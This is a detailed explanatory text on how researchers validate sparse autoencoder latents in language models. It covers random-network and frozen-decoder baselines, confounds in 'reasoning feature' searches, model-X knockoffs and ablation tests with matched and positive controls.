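A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents without labels, so researchers usually judge it by how well its latents can be explained and how well it rebuilds the activations. To test whether these scores would drop if something essential were missing, one team replaced the language model with a random one, and another kept the model but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values.

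An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into latent activations $f_i(x)$, most of which are zero, and the decoder gives each latent a direction $d_i$ and adds the directions up to get a reconstruction, $\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second keeps most latents silent. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each token.

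### SAEs on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
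| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Untrained | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

In all three random versions, a token still has the same embedding wherever it occurs. The noise control removes even that link between the text and the activations.

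Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled the latents and scored the labels by fuzzing, the marked-token test from the previous section. Fuzzing takes less compute than predicting the activation at every token. They reported the scores as the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained model and the three random versions scored much higher, and in the largest model their curves overlapped across the layers. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results in the two model sizes where the team tried it.

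With 100 latents per SAE, the test cannot detect small differences in average score. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, each average has a standard error of 0.015, and two averages must differ by about 0.04 for the test to distinguish them. The experiment shows that training affects the average score much less than removing the tokens' identities does, but it does not show that training has no effect.

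The score also didn't distinguish a deliberately poor SAE from better ones. On the billion-parameter model, the team trained an SAE with two latents per activation dimension instead of 64, and four active latents per token instead of 32. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its latents scored about as well as those of the other SAEs.

### Latents tied to a single token

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to give simpler latents. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over the texts used to write its label. The token entropy is

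$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Token entropy differed between the trained and random networks. In trained models, it rose with depth, so latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way.

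One latent from a random version of the largest model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another responded to "papers" whether the text was about sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. By contrast, a latent from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

Single-token latents are easy to explain, which is probably why random networks score so well. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. This relation was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. The average score over all latents hides this difference.

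The true difference in entropy is probably somewhat larger than the measured one, because the limited-sampling bias described for spike counts lowers the estimate for a latent that responds to many tokens but not for a latent that can respond to only one token.

Token entropy is a poor measure of how abstract a latent is. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its latents responded to a mixture of tokens with no clear pattern. A latent can also have zero entropy and still depend on context. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports more than a hundred latents in one SAE that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing.

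Trained networks have single-token latents too. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million latents from five models and found that the single-token ones were concentrated in the first layer. A single-token latent in a trained model is therefore very weak evidence that the model learned anything beyond telling tokens apart, though it is not a sign that the SAE failed.

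### The earlier result from a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random network in 2023 and drawn a more favourable conclusion. They trained SAEs on a one-layer language model, then shuffled the entries within each weight matrix and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. This SAE also had many single-token latents, such as ones for "span" and "nature". Other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. The researchers concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone could explain.

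Heap and colleagues report that automated scores also separated the trained and random models in that study. The two studies have similar findings about what random networks produce, and differ mainly on whether the scores distinguish random networks from trained ones. Model size may explain part of this difference, since scores also differed between the trained and random versions of the smallest Pythia models.

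The methods also differed. Bricken and colleagues used texts from across each latent's activation range and had a language model predict how strongly the latent would activate, which is harder than judging whether a marked token fits. They also took activations from neurons inside the layer, while Heap and colleagues took them from the residual stream. The residual stream still includes the token's original embedding, so the token's identity is probably still easy to read from it.

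### Structure that survives random weights

Latents from a random network can be accurate descriptions of the text. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The random layer changes the directions but not $z$, so the same few components are active on the same inputs. If the token embeddings have this kind of sparse structure, an SAE may find it after the random layer too.

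A random network can also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed two sets of simulated inputs, one with sparse structure and one of Gaussian noise, through a small random network with a nonlinear layer. SAEs could reconstruct the structured inputs with far fewer active latents than the noise. This difference almost disappeared for the network's outputs, because both sets were fairly sparse. The team did not determine which effect matters more in language models. But the noise control shows that sparsity alone is not enough to get good labels, so preserved token identity probably accounts for most of the scores.

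Chess data gives a different result. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the way words are. Another likely reason is that the network has to combine several moves to represent a fork, since no single move in the input reveals one.

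### Recovering known directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoder instead of the language model. They first made artificial activations, each the sum of a few of 3,200 known directions, and then checked how many of these directions the autoencoder recovered.

In the harder setting, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the easier setting and 43% in the harder one, which shows that the other designs missed many directions that an SAE can find.

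The artificial directions were active independently of one another, which is unrealistic, so Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial directions are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. TopK again did best. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on how many latents were active, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs.

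Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, got better results on the same benchmark. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs using the benchmark's recommended settings, and their average similarity to the true directions was between 0.56 and 0.79. This average covers only matched pairs of latents and directions, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that how much an SAE recovers depends heavily on how researchers train it and measure the result.

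### Three baselines with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose parameters could not all be trained freely.

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets the directions turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.
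- The Frozen Encoder keeps random encoder weights, so each latent's activation depends on a random projection of the input. The decoder still learns which direction each latent should add.

The team trained these versions on two layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B and compared them on several measures. To measure interpretability, they had a language model label 200 latents per SAE, then use each label to try to tell 50 texts that activated the latent from 50 that didn't. For sparse probing, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, and trained a probe on that latent alone.

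The causal editing test changes some of the latents on a word such as "Paris" to their values on "Tokyo". An edit meant to change only the country should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages the edit's success at changing the chosen fact and its success at leaving the others unchanged.

In the main results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives more detail for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents per token.

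| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The headline probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder, and the headline editing figure comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Choosing the best baseline separately for each measure introduces a mild selection bias in favour of the baselines.

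### How random the baselines are

The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a frozen decoder train the whole encoder, so they are not random baselines on these two measures. The Frozen Encoder is the relevant baseline, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7 in the BatchTopK design, and its probing score was 0.64 compared with 0.72.

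That 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. Unlike the chance hits in earlier sections, these correlations persist on new data, because a random projection of a trained model's activations can be truly related to a concept. But the best projection was found by searching through many, so its success is not evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

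The Soft-Frozen Decoder is much less random than its name suggests, because it can still learn a great deal while its directions stay close to their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any decoder direction being able to align exactly with a given true direction is practically zero, but a partial match may be enough. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can also reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

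Tightening the constraint to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a direction learned in training. Explained variance then fell from 0.79 to 0.69, probing from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues take the small drops in probing and editing as evidence that these measures are insensitive to what the decoder learns. That is plausible for probing, which does not use the decoder, but the editing result may only mean that a partial match is enough for editing.

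They have better evidence that ordinary training also changes the directions little at first. In one SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with a final value of 0.86, while most directions were still close to where they started. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well mainly by choosing well among nearly random directions.

By a rough calculation, a purely random dictionary can explain about 41% of an activation. The SAEs on Gemma had 73,728 latents. If their directions are random, the 160 closest to any given activation have an average cosine similarity of about 0.066 with it, and their squared similarities add up to $s\approx0.69$. Adding these directions in proportion to their similarities explains a share $s/(1+s)$ of the activation, which gives the 41%. The same calculation applies to activations that are pure noise. Korznikov and colleagues' Frozen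 Decoder reached 43% when they drew its directions uniformly at random. The 57% in the table comes from a version whose starting directions followed the correlations in the model's real activations, so it had some information about the model before training.

### What counts as matching

The editing score also needs a different chance level. An edit that changes nothing fails to alter the chosen fact but leaves all the others alone, so it should score about 0.5. On layer 12 of Gemma, the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to the score for changing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is a real effect. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close to those scores, but neither they nor the trained SAEs could edit much, so the comparison is weak evidence about what SAEs learn.

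Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. Chanin ran common SAE benchmarks five times on the same SAE with different random seeds to find how large a difference between two single scores must be to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for interpretability, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. It was 0.035 for probing with one latent, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise. For editing, the threshold was only 0.004, but retraining the SAE adds far more variation than rerunning the benchmark. The versions that scored 0.73 and 0.72 on editing at layer 12 had standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05 across Korznikov and colleagues' three training seeds, so the difference between them is well within the noise.

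If a comparison with three seeds finds no difference between two methods, that is weak evidence that they are equal. Korznikov and colleagues ran one-sided tests of whether the trained SAEs were better than the baselines, and their detailed results differ sharply between types of baseline.

| Baseline | Trained SAE significantly better at probing | Trained SAE significantly better at editing |
|---|---|---|
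| Decoder or encoder fully frozen | 19 of 24 comparisons | 20 of 24 comparisons |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 2 of 6 comparisons | 0 of 6 comparisons |

The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. So SAEs usually beat baselines with a completely random part, although often by less than one might expect. They often fail to beat the baseline that can still learn most of what an SAE learns.

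### Weak measures or weak autoencoders

Both teams now direct their criticism mainly at the measures. The first version of Heap and colleagues' paper, in January 2025, was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but its title at ICLR 2026 was about interpretability metrics. The team says explicitly that it is not claiming SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues still state in the abstract of their latest preprint that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes a narrower claim in its ICML 2026 abstract, that current measures cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

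The narrower claim is well supported. Chanin found that at some settings, two other common benchmarks, which test what happens when latents are removed, gave SAEs lower scores as training continued. Taken literally, this would mean training makes an SAE worse. One of these benchmarks also ranked a perfect artificial SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Probing did better and generally agreed with the true quality of the artificial SAEs, but a standard version of it could not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

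The broader claim, that SAEs recover little of what a model represents, has less direct support. The synthetic test is the best evidence for it, but its result depends on the SAE design. Korznikov and colleagues argue that TopK's advantage does not carry over to real models, because frozen versions of TopK also do well on them. But their argument relies on measures that, by their own account, cannot show whether an SAE has recovered the right directions. Stronger evidence than this argument comes from a study cited by Chanin, in which only about 30% of latents recurred when researchers retrained the same SAE with a different seed. That makes it hard to treat an SAE's latents as a unique list of the model's concepts, though a latent that does not recur can still track something real.

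In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter reported that several interpretability researchers considered the result from random networks valid but partly a product of the automated labelling method. The commenter was also unsurprised that SAEs might learn features of the data instead of the model. This is a fair defence of the latents as descriptions of text, but it concedes that they may not show what a model has learned.

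### What a random network is a null for

Random networks and frozen autoencoders test different claims. Random weights are a null for the claim that training created a relation, not for the claim that the relation exists. If a trained network and a random one both give a latent for "Stark", both latents track that token, but neither is evidence that training taught the model to represent it. A frozen autoencoder tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned about a given model.

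A random language model, used as a null, preserves a property researchers already know about, which is that activations contain information about the input tokens. Rubinov's stricter null for brain networks also preserves something already known.

Some latents may pass this test even when the averages are equal. Researchers could compare a latent from a trained model with latents of similar token entropy from many random copies. A latent that responds to varied tokens and has an accurate label would stand out, since such latents seem to be rare in random networks.

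Bricken and colleagues suggested another test, based on a latent's effect on the model's output. SAE training doesn't use the part of the model after the activations, so if a latent's effects on the output match its label, the match must come from the model and not just from correlations in the text. A latent for DNA sequences, for example, made tokens such as "AGT" more likely. When a language model used labels to predict which tokens a latent would promote, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% by chance. A random network should fail this test, because its output weights have not been trained and so don't reflect which tokens belong together.

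A still harder test would replace the latents' real activations with ones predicted from their labels and check whether the language model still works. Bricken and colleagues proposed this but considered the simplest version too expensive. Paulo and Belrose say a later attempt had mostly negative results. Labels good enough to tell active texts from random ones can therefore still leave out much of the information the model depends on.

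## Latents selected for a concept: reasoning, sentiment and next words

Researchers often choose a concept first, then search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for the latents that track it best. Recent studies have tested latents selected to track reasoning, positive sentiment or the next word in a text.

### Reasoning latents and stock phrases

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing each latent's activity on such step-by-step text with its activity on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, repeated this search and then tried to refute its results.

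They used 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, each cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning texts came from either worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or step-by-step answers to general questions. For each latent, they took the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They kept the 100 latents with the largest d in each of 14 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts.

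These candidates respond more to the reasoning texts than to web pages, and chance does not explain the difference. Each had to pass a Bonferroni correction, and their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04. But reasoning texts also differ from web pages in vocabulary and style, with many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down". Shuffling the labels removes these differences along with any difference in reasoning, so a permutation test cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of vocabulary and style.

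To test for this, the team found the tokens that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight ways of doing so, such as putting three tokens at the start, and kept the one with the largest effect. The table combines the 14 configurations.

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
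| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible or not significant | Mostly below 0.2 | 26% |

The share of latents with at least a small effect ranged from 45% to 90% across configurations. In eight more runs, with other models or other ways of ranking latents, it ranged from 43% to 96%.

Keeping the best of eight attempts inflates the effect only slightly. With 500 texts in each group, d has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance alone would push fewer than 1% of latents past 0.2 even with eight attempts. A bigger weakness is that the team compared the altered texts with texts that had nothing inserted, since any three out-of-place words might change a latent's activation. Inserting tokens that do not normally activate the latent would have been a better null.

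A latent that responds to typical tokens may still be linked to reasoning. One that tracked a change of mind, for example, would probably be most active on "wait". The size of the effect is therefore more informative than its presence. In one layer of Gemma-3-4B, the inserted tokens produced an average d of 1.41, compared with 0.89 for real mathematical reasoning, so a few words were more than enough to account for the difference. In Gemma-2-2B, they produced only 0.28, compared with 0.64 for real reasoning.

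### The search for counterexamples

Inserted tokens had little effect on the remaining 364 candidates. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them, up to 20 per configuration. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, analyze the texts that most activated each latent, propose what pattern the latent responded to, and write two kinds of counterexample. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it raised the latent above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase that kept the reasoning counted as a false negative if the latent stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once three of each kind had met these thresholds.

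None of the 248 latents survived. Gemini, which also gave the final verdict, classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. None of the 126 latents tested in the further runs survived either.

One latent, for example, was active on phrases such as "First, I should consider" and also strongly active on a description of someone organising server racks. It was barely active on a reworded solution to a subtraction problem about stickers, although the arithmetic was the same.

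If nothing passes a test, we need a positive control, such as a unit known to track reasoning, to show that something could pass. No such unit was available. The test is also strict. A latent that wrongly responded to one in ten of the texts written to fool it would produce three or more false positives in 50 attempts 89% of the time.

In practice, though, counterexamples were easy to find. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents, three quarters of which needed at most two. For those latents, at least three of the first ten attempts of each kind must have succeeded, which is a high failure rate for a supposed reasoning detector. But some of the false positives are debatable. One text describes working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes, and many people would call that reasoning.

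The team limits its conclusion to single latents and accepts that reasoning may be spread over many. It also offers a mathematical argument for why an SAE would favour stock phrases. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ lowers each latent's activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any that would fall below it. Suppose the word "wait" contributes 1 unit along a single direction, and the varied content of the reasoning contributes the same total squared size spread over 100 directions at right angles, or about 0.1 along each. With $\lambda=0.5$, the SAE keeps 56% of the squared size of the "wait" contribution and only about 0.2% of that of the reasoning. This shows how an SAE could miss reasoning, but it assumes reasoning is spread out in this way, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

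The selected latents also depended on the texts. In the Gemma-3 models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents. This is still more overlap than expected by chance, since two random selections would share fewer than one on average.

A similar confound affects comparisons between good and bad reasoning. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports that 99% of the good solutions in its data contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Latents that separate the two groups may therefore only detect a finished solution. The paper also reports that selecting the latents exaggerated the separation, another case of circular analysis. On a scale where 1 means two perfectly distinct clusters, the full set of latents scored 0.005 and the selected ones 0.79.

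### How knockoffs work

Latents also correlate with one another. If one latent tracks sentiment, others that are active on the same texts will correlate with sentiment too, and a test of each latent on its own may accept them all. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that tests whether a latent adds information about the concept beyond what the other latents already provide. It also controls the false discovery rate. It has four steps:

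1. Make an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. The copies must be so similar to the originals that swapping any latents with their copies would leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged.
2. Train one classifier on the originals and the copies together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which gives latent $j$ a weight $\beta_j$ and its copy a weight $\tilde\beta_j$.
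3. Calculate $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$, which is large when the classifier relies on the original much more than on the copy.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

and accept every latent with $W_j\ge t$, where $q$ is the target false discovery rate.

The last step works because a latent that adds nothing to the classifier is as likely to have a negative $W$ as a positive one, since the latent and its copy are equally useful. The number of latents with $W \leq -t$ therefore estimates the number of useless latents with $W \geq t$. The copies serve as a null distribution that preserves the correlations between latents.

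Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 latents, but this way of making copies needs more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target rate of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a value of −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, about 13 of the 129 are likely to be false discoveries.

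### Are the other latents noise?

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents encode information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The conclusion about the 75% does not follow, because failing a test is not evidence that an effect is absent unless the test would probably have detected it.

Redundancy is one reason a real sentiment latent might fail. If two latents respond to nearly the same negative words, each adds little once the classifier has the other, and both may miss the threshold. Weak copies are another. Enkhbayar made the copies with

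$$\tilde X=X(I-\Sigma^{-1}S)+UL^{\top},\qquad LL^{\top}=2S-S\Sigma^{-1}S$$

where $X$ holds the activations with their averages removed, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, $U$ is random noise and $S=sI$. The number $s$ controls how much a copy differs from its original, and it can be no larger than twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. When latents are strongly correlated, that eigenvalue is close to zero. The copies are then almost identical to the originals, and even an informative latent barely beats its copy.

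The signs of $W$ also suggest that the test missed some latents. Of the 512 values, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Useless latents should be split evenly between these two groups, so the excess of 152 is a rough estimate of how many latents carry information, with a standard error of about 20. The accepted set should contain only about 116 true discoveries. The estimate of 152 is itself probably too low, because a weakly informative latent has a negative $W$ nearly as often as a positive one.

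A latent that carries no information about sentiment may still track something else, such as commas, names or the past tense, so it isn't necessarily noise. The 25% also applies only to the 512 most active latents, which are 1.6% of the dictionary. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this filter may miss rare but important latents. For example, it would probably have excluded a latent for a strong but unusual word of praise.

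Enkhbayar also interprets the latents with the most negative values of $W$, the lowest of which was −0.445, as misleading. But useless latents are expected to produce negative values, which the method uses to estimate the number of false discoveries. A negative value alone is therefore not evidence that a latent is misleading.

The accepted latents are also less certain than the 10% target suggests. The formula above gives valid copies only if the activations follow a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One accepted latent was zero on about 95% of the sentences, while its copy would almost never be exactly zero. The guarantee therefore does not strictly hold, although the error may be small because a linear classifier depends mainly on averages and correlations, which the copies match. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would be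 a useful check, since it should then accept no latents in at least 90% of runs. Another run could also select a somewhat different set, because the copies are random and Enkhbayar used a single random seed.

The reported accuracy of 77.4% is also inconclusive because it was measured on the training sentences. The paper attributes it in one place to a classifier that used only the 129 accepted latents and in another to one that used all 512 latents and their copies. The larger classifier has 1,024 inputs, and an ordinary linear fit with that many would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 training sentences even if the labels were random. The penalty on large weights lowers that figure, but 77.4% is still weak evidence without a score on new sentences.

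Even a perfect version of this test would show only that a latent predicts sentiment, not that the model uses the latent. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* instead compares the model's behaviour with and without each latent, and controls the false discovery rate across these ablations. The method accumulates evidence as more texts come in, and researchers can stop at any point without raising the rate of false claims. This guarantee holds however strongly the latents depend on one another.

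### Enrichment for the next word

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests how often a statistical association survives ablation. It names a latent after its most enriched next token if that token's enrichment is above four.

The researchers trained four SAEs, one on each of two layers of Pythia-160M and two layers of Pythia-410M. They used 60% of 1,200 sequences of Wikipedia text to train the SAEs, 20% to name the latents and 20% for the ablations. The three sets came from different articles, so an accidental pattern in the naming articles could not also help a latent pass the ablation test.

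Enrichment is unreliable for rare tokens, much as the Skaggs index is for place cells that rarely fire. Suppose a latent is active at 100 of 30,000 positions in a text, and a token occurs only once. If the latent happens to be active there, the enrichment is (1/100)/(1/30,000), or 300. A token that occurs 50 times, always where the latent is active, also scores 300. In the researchers' first attempt, the highest-scoring latents had tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times, so the researchers then required at least 60 occurrences.

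They then checked the enrichment test against four nulls in each setting: a random direction, a highly enriched latent's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a latent that was almost never active. All 16 nulls failed the test, with an enrichment of at most 1.2. These nulls were a weak check, as the researchers themselves say. They made the shuffled and noisy versions from latents with scores of 137 to 187. Each null was also a single candidate, whereas the latents under study were the 150 highest-scoring ones from a dictionary of 6,144 or 8,192. A fairer null would have been the highest-scoring of thousands of random directions.

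### Ablation against matched controls

To test the 600 selected latents, the researchers subtracted each one's contribution from the model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They calculated

$$S=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error}}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction loss where the next token is the latent's concept and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase everywhere else. An ablation supported the name if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive.

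The researchers matched each selected latent with three control latents from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different top token. They tested these controls on the selected latent's concept. They also ran a positive control to check whether the ablation test could detect a real effect, removing the direction along which the model's score for the concept token rises fastest. This should hurt the prediction of that token more than the prediction of other tokens.

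| Setting | Latents tested | Selected latents supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | – | – |

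The selected latents passed far more often than the controls, so enrichment is informative, but more than half of the strongly enriched latents failed. The 95% interval for the difference in pass rate between selected latents and controls is 29 to 58 percentage points, after accounting for many latents sharing a concept.

The 0.5% figure slightly understates how often the controls passed, because a set of three controls counted as supported only if most of them passed, while each selected latent had a single test. With one control per latent, the rate was 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance with a cutoff of 1.96.

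A more serious limitation is that the controls match a latent's overall activity but not the positions where it is active. A latent enriched for a token is, by definition, often active just before that token, while a control with a different top token may be inactive there. Removing almost anything from the activations at those positions could make the prediction worse, so some of the 45% may reflect where the latent is active rather than what it contributes. Subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude at the same positions would test this.

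Only 405 of the 600 selected latents were tested. Four had no suitable control, and for 191 the concept was too rare in the last block of text. Of these 191, 118 had the same concept, the token "send" at the end of the name "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the naming block, all in one article, and never in the ablation block. Nearly a fifth of the selected latents were therefore named from a single article. If all 191 count as unsupported, the overall rate falls from 45% to 31%, though nobody has tested them.

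The researchers chose the main comparison in advance, but they changed the procedure after a first run in which 46% of selected latents and 7% of controls passed. The changes included the separate block for naming, a new definition of the concept and more closely matched controls. Because they made these changes after seeing a result, the final figures are weaker evidence than a fully planned test would provide. The difference was large in both versions, which is reassuring.

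### What a failed ablation means

The positive controls did not work in Pythia-410M. In layer 8, removing the chosen direction nearly always hurt other predictions more than it hurt prediction of the concept. The researchers therefore relied on the controls only in Pythia-160M, where the test detected 90% of the controls and supported 40% of the selected latents.

That 90% is probably too high, because the researchers estimated each direction from the same text they tested it on and used the same score to decide whether a control was valid and whether the test had detected it. In Pythia-410M, the ablation test detected only 7% of the positive controls but supported 42% of the selected latents in the same layer, so its failure on the controls does not show that it was unable to detect effects there.

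The researchers also activated each latent where it was normally inactive and checked whether this helped the model predict the concept. Of the 405 latents, 65% passed this test, a higher rate than for ablation. They included 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test, so 70% passed at least one test. The activation test had no matched controls and was not the planned one, and giving each latent two chances to pass raises the pass rate. Still, the result suggests that many of the failures were specific to ablation.

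Redundancy could explain some of them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents whose decoder direction closely matched the embedding of a single token. They selected them without using activations, which avoids the circularity of choosing a latent for its activity. Removing these latents significantly lowered the model's score for the token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But in one family of SAEs, the token's rank among the model's predictions returned to within a factor of two of the original 96–98% of the time. The damage was more lasting in two other families. The result of an ablation can therefore depend on how researchers trained the SAE, even for the simplest concepts.

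A better statistical test of association may not help much in choosing latents to change what a model does. Guo and colleagues selected latents with an importance test designed for correlated variables, followed by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They then pushed the model's activations along each selected latent's direction and measured the effect on its answer. The latent with the highest importance score had the largest effect in only 3 of 28 combinations of model and task. Ranking the same latents by the model's gradients identified the latent with the largest effect in 16.

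One reason for such mismatches is that a latent can affect the answer from a token that a probe does not read. In three of the four models, about a third of the selected latents had an effect according to the gradients but almost none according to a probe that read only the last token of the prompt. Nearly all of these latents were active only on earlier tokens and influenced the answer from there.

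## The corrections applied to one sparse latent

Suppose a researcher is looking for a latent that encodes legal language. The sparse autoencoder has 16,384 latents, and the researcher has 1,000 texts, half of them legal. For each text, the researcher records only whether each latent was active. This example is invented, and the author calculated its figures.

### Bias in a single score

If the texts are independent, the formula from the section on spike counts gives a bias of 1/(2 × 1,000 × 0.693), or about 0.0007 bits, in a latent's mutual information. A perfect detector of legal language would carry 1 bit, so this bias hardly matters.

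Finer measurements increase the bias. If the researcher sorts activations into 20 bins and compares them with 45 part-of-speech labels on 10,000 tokens, the bias is (19 × 44)/(2 × 10,000 × 0.693), or 0.06 bits. This is more than 80 times the earlier figure, despite ten times as many observations.

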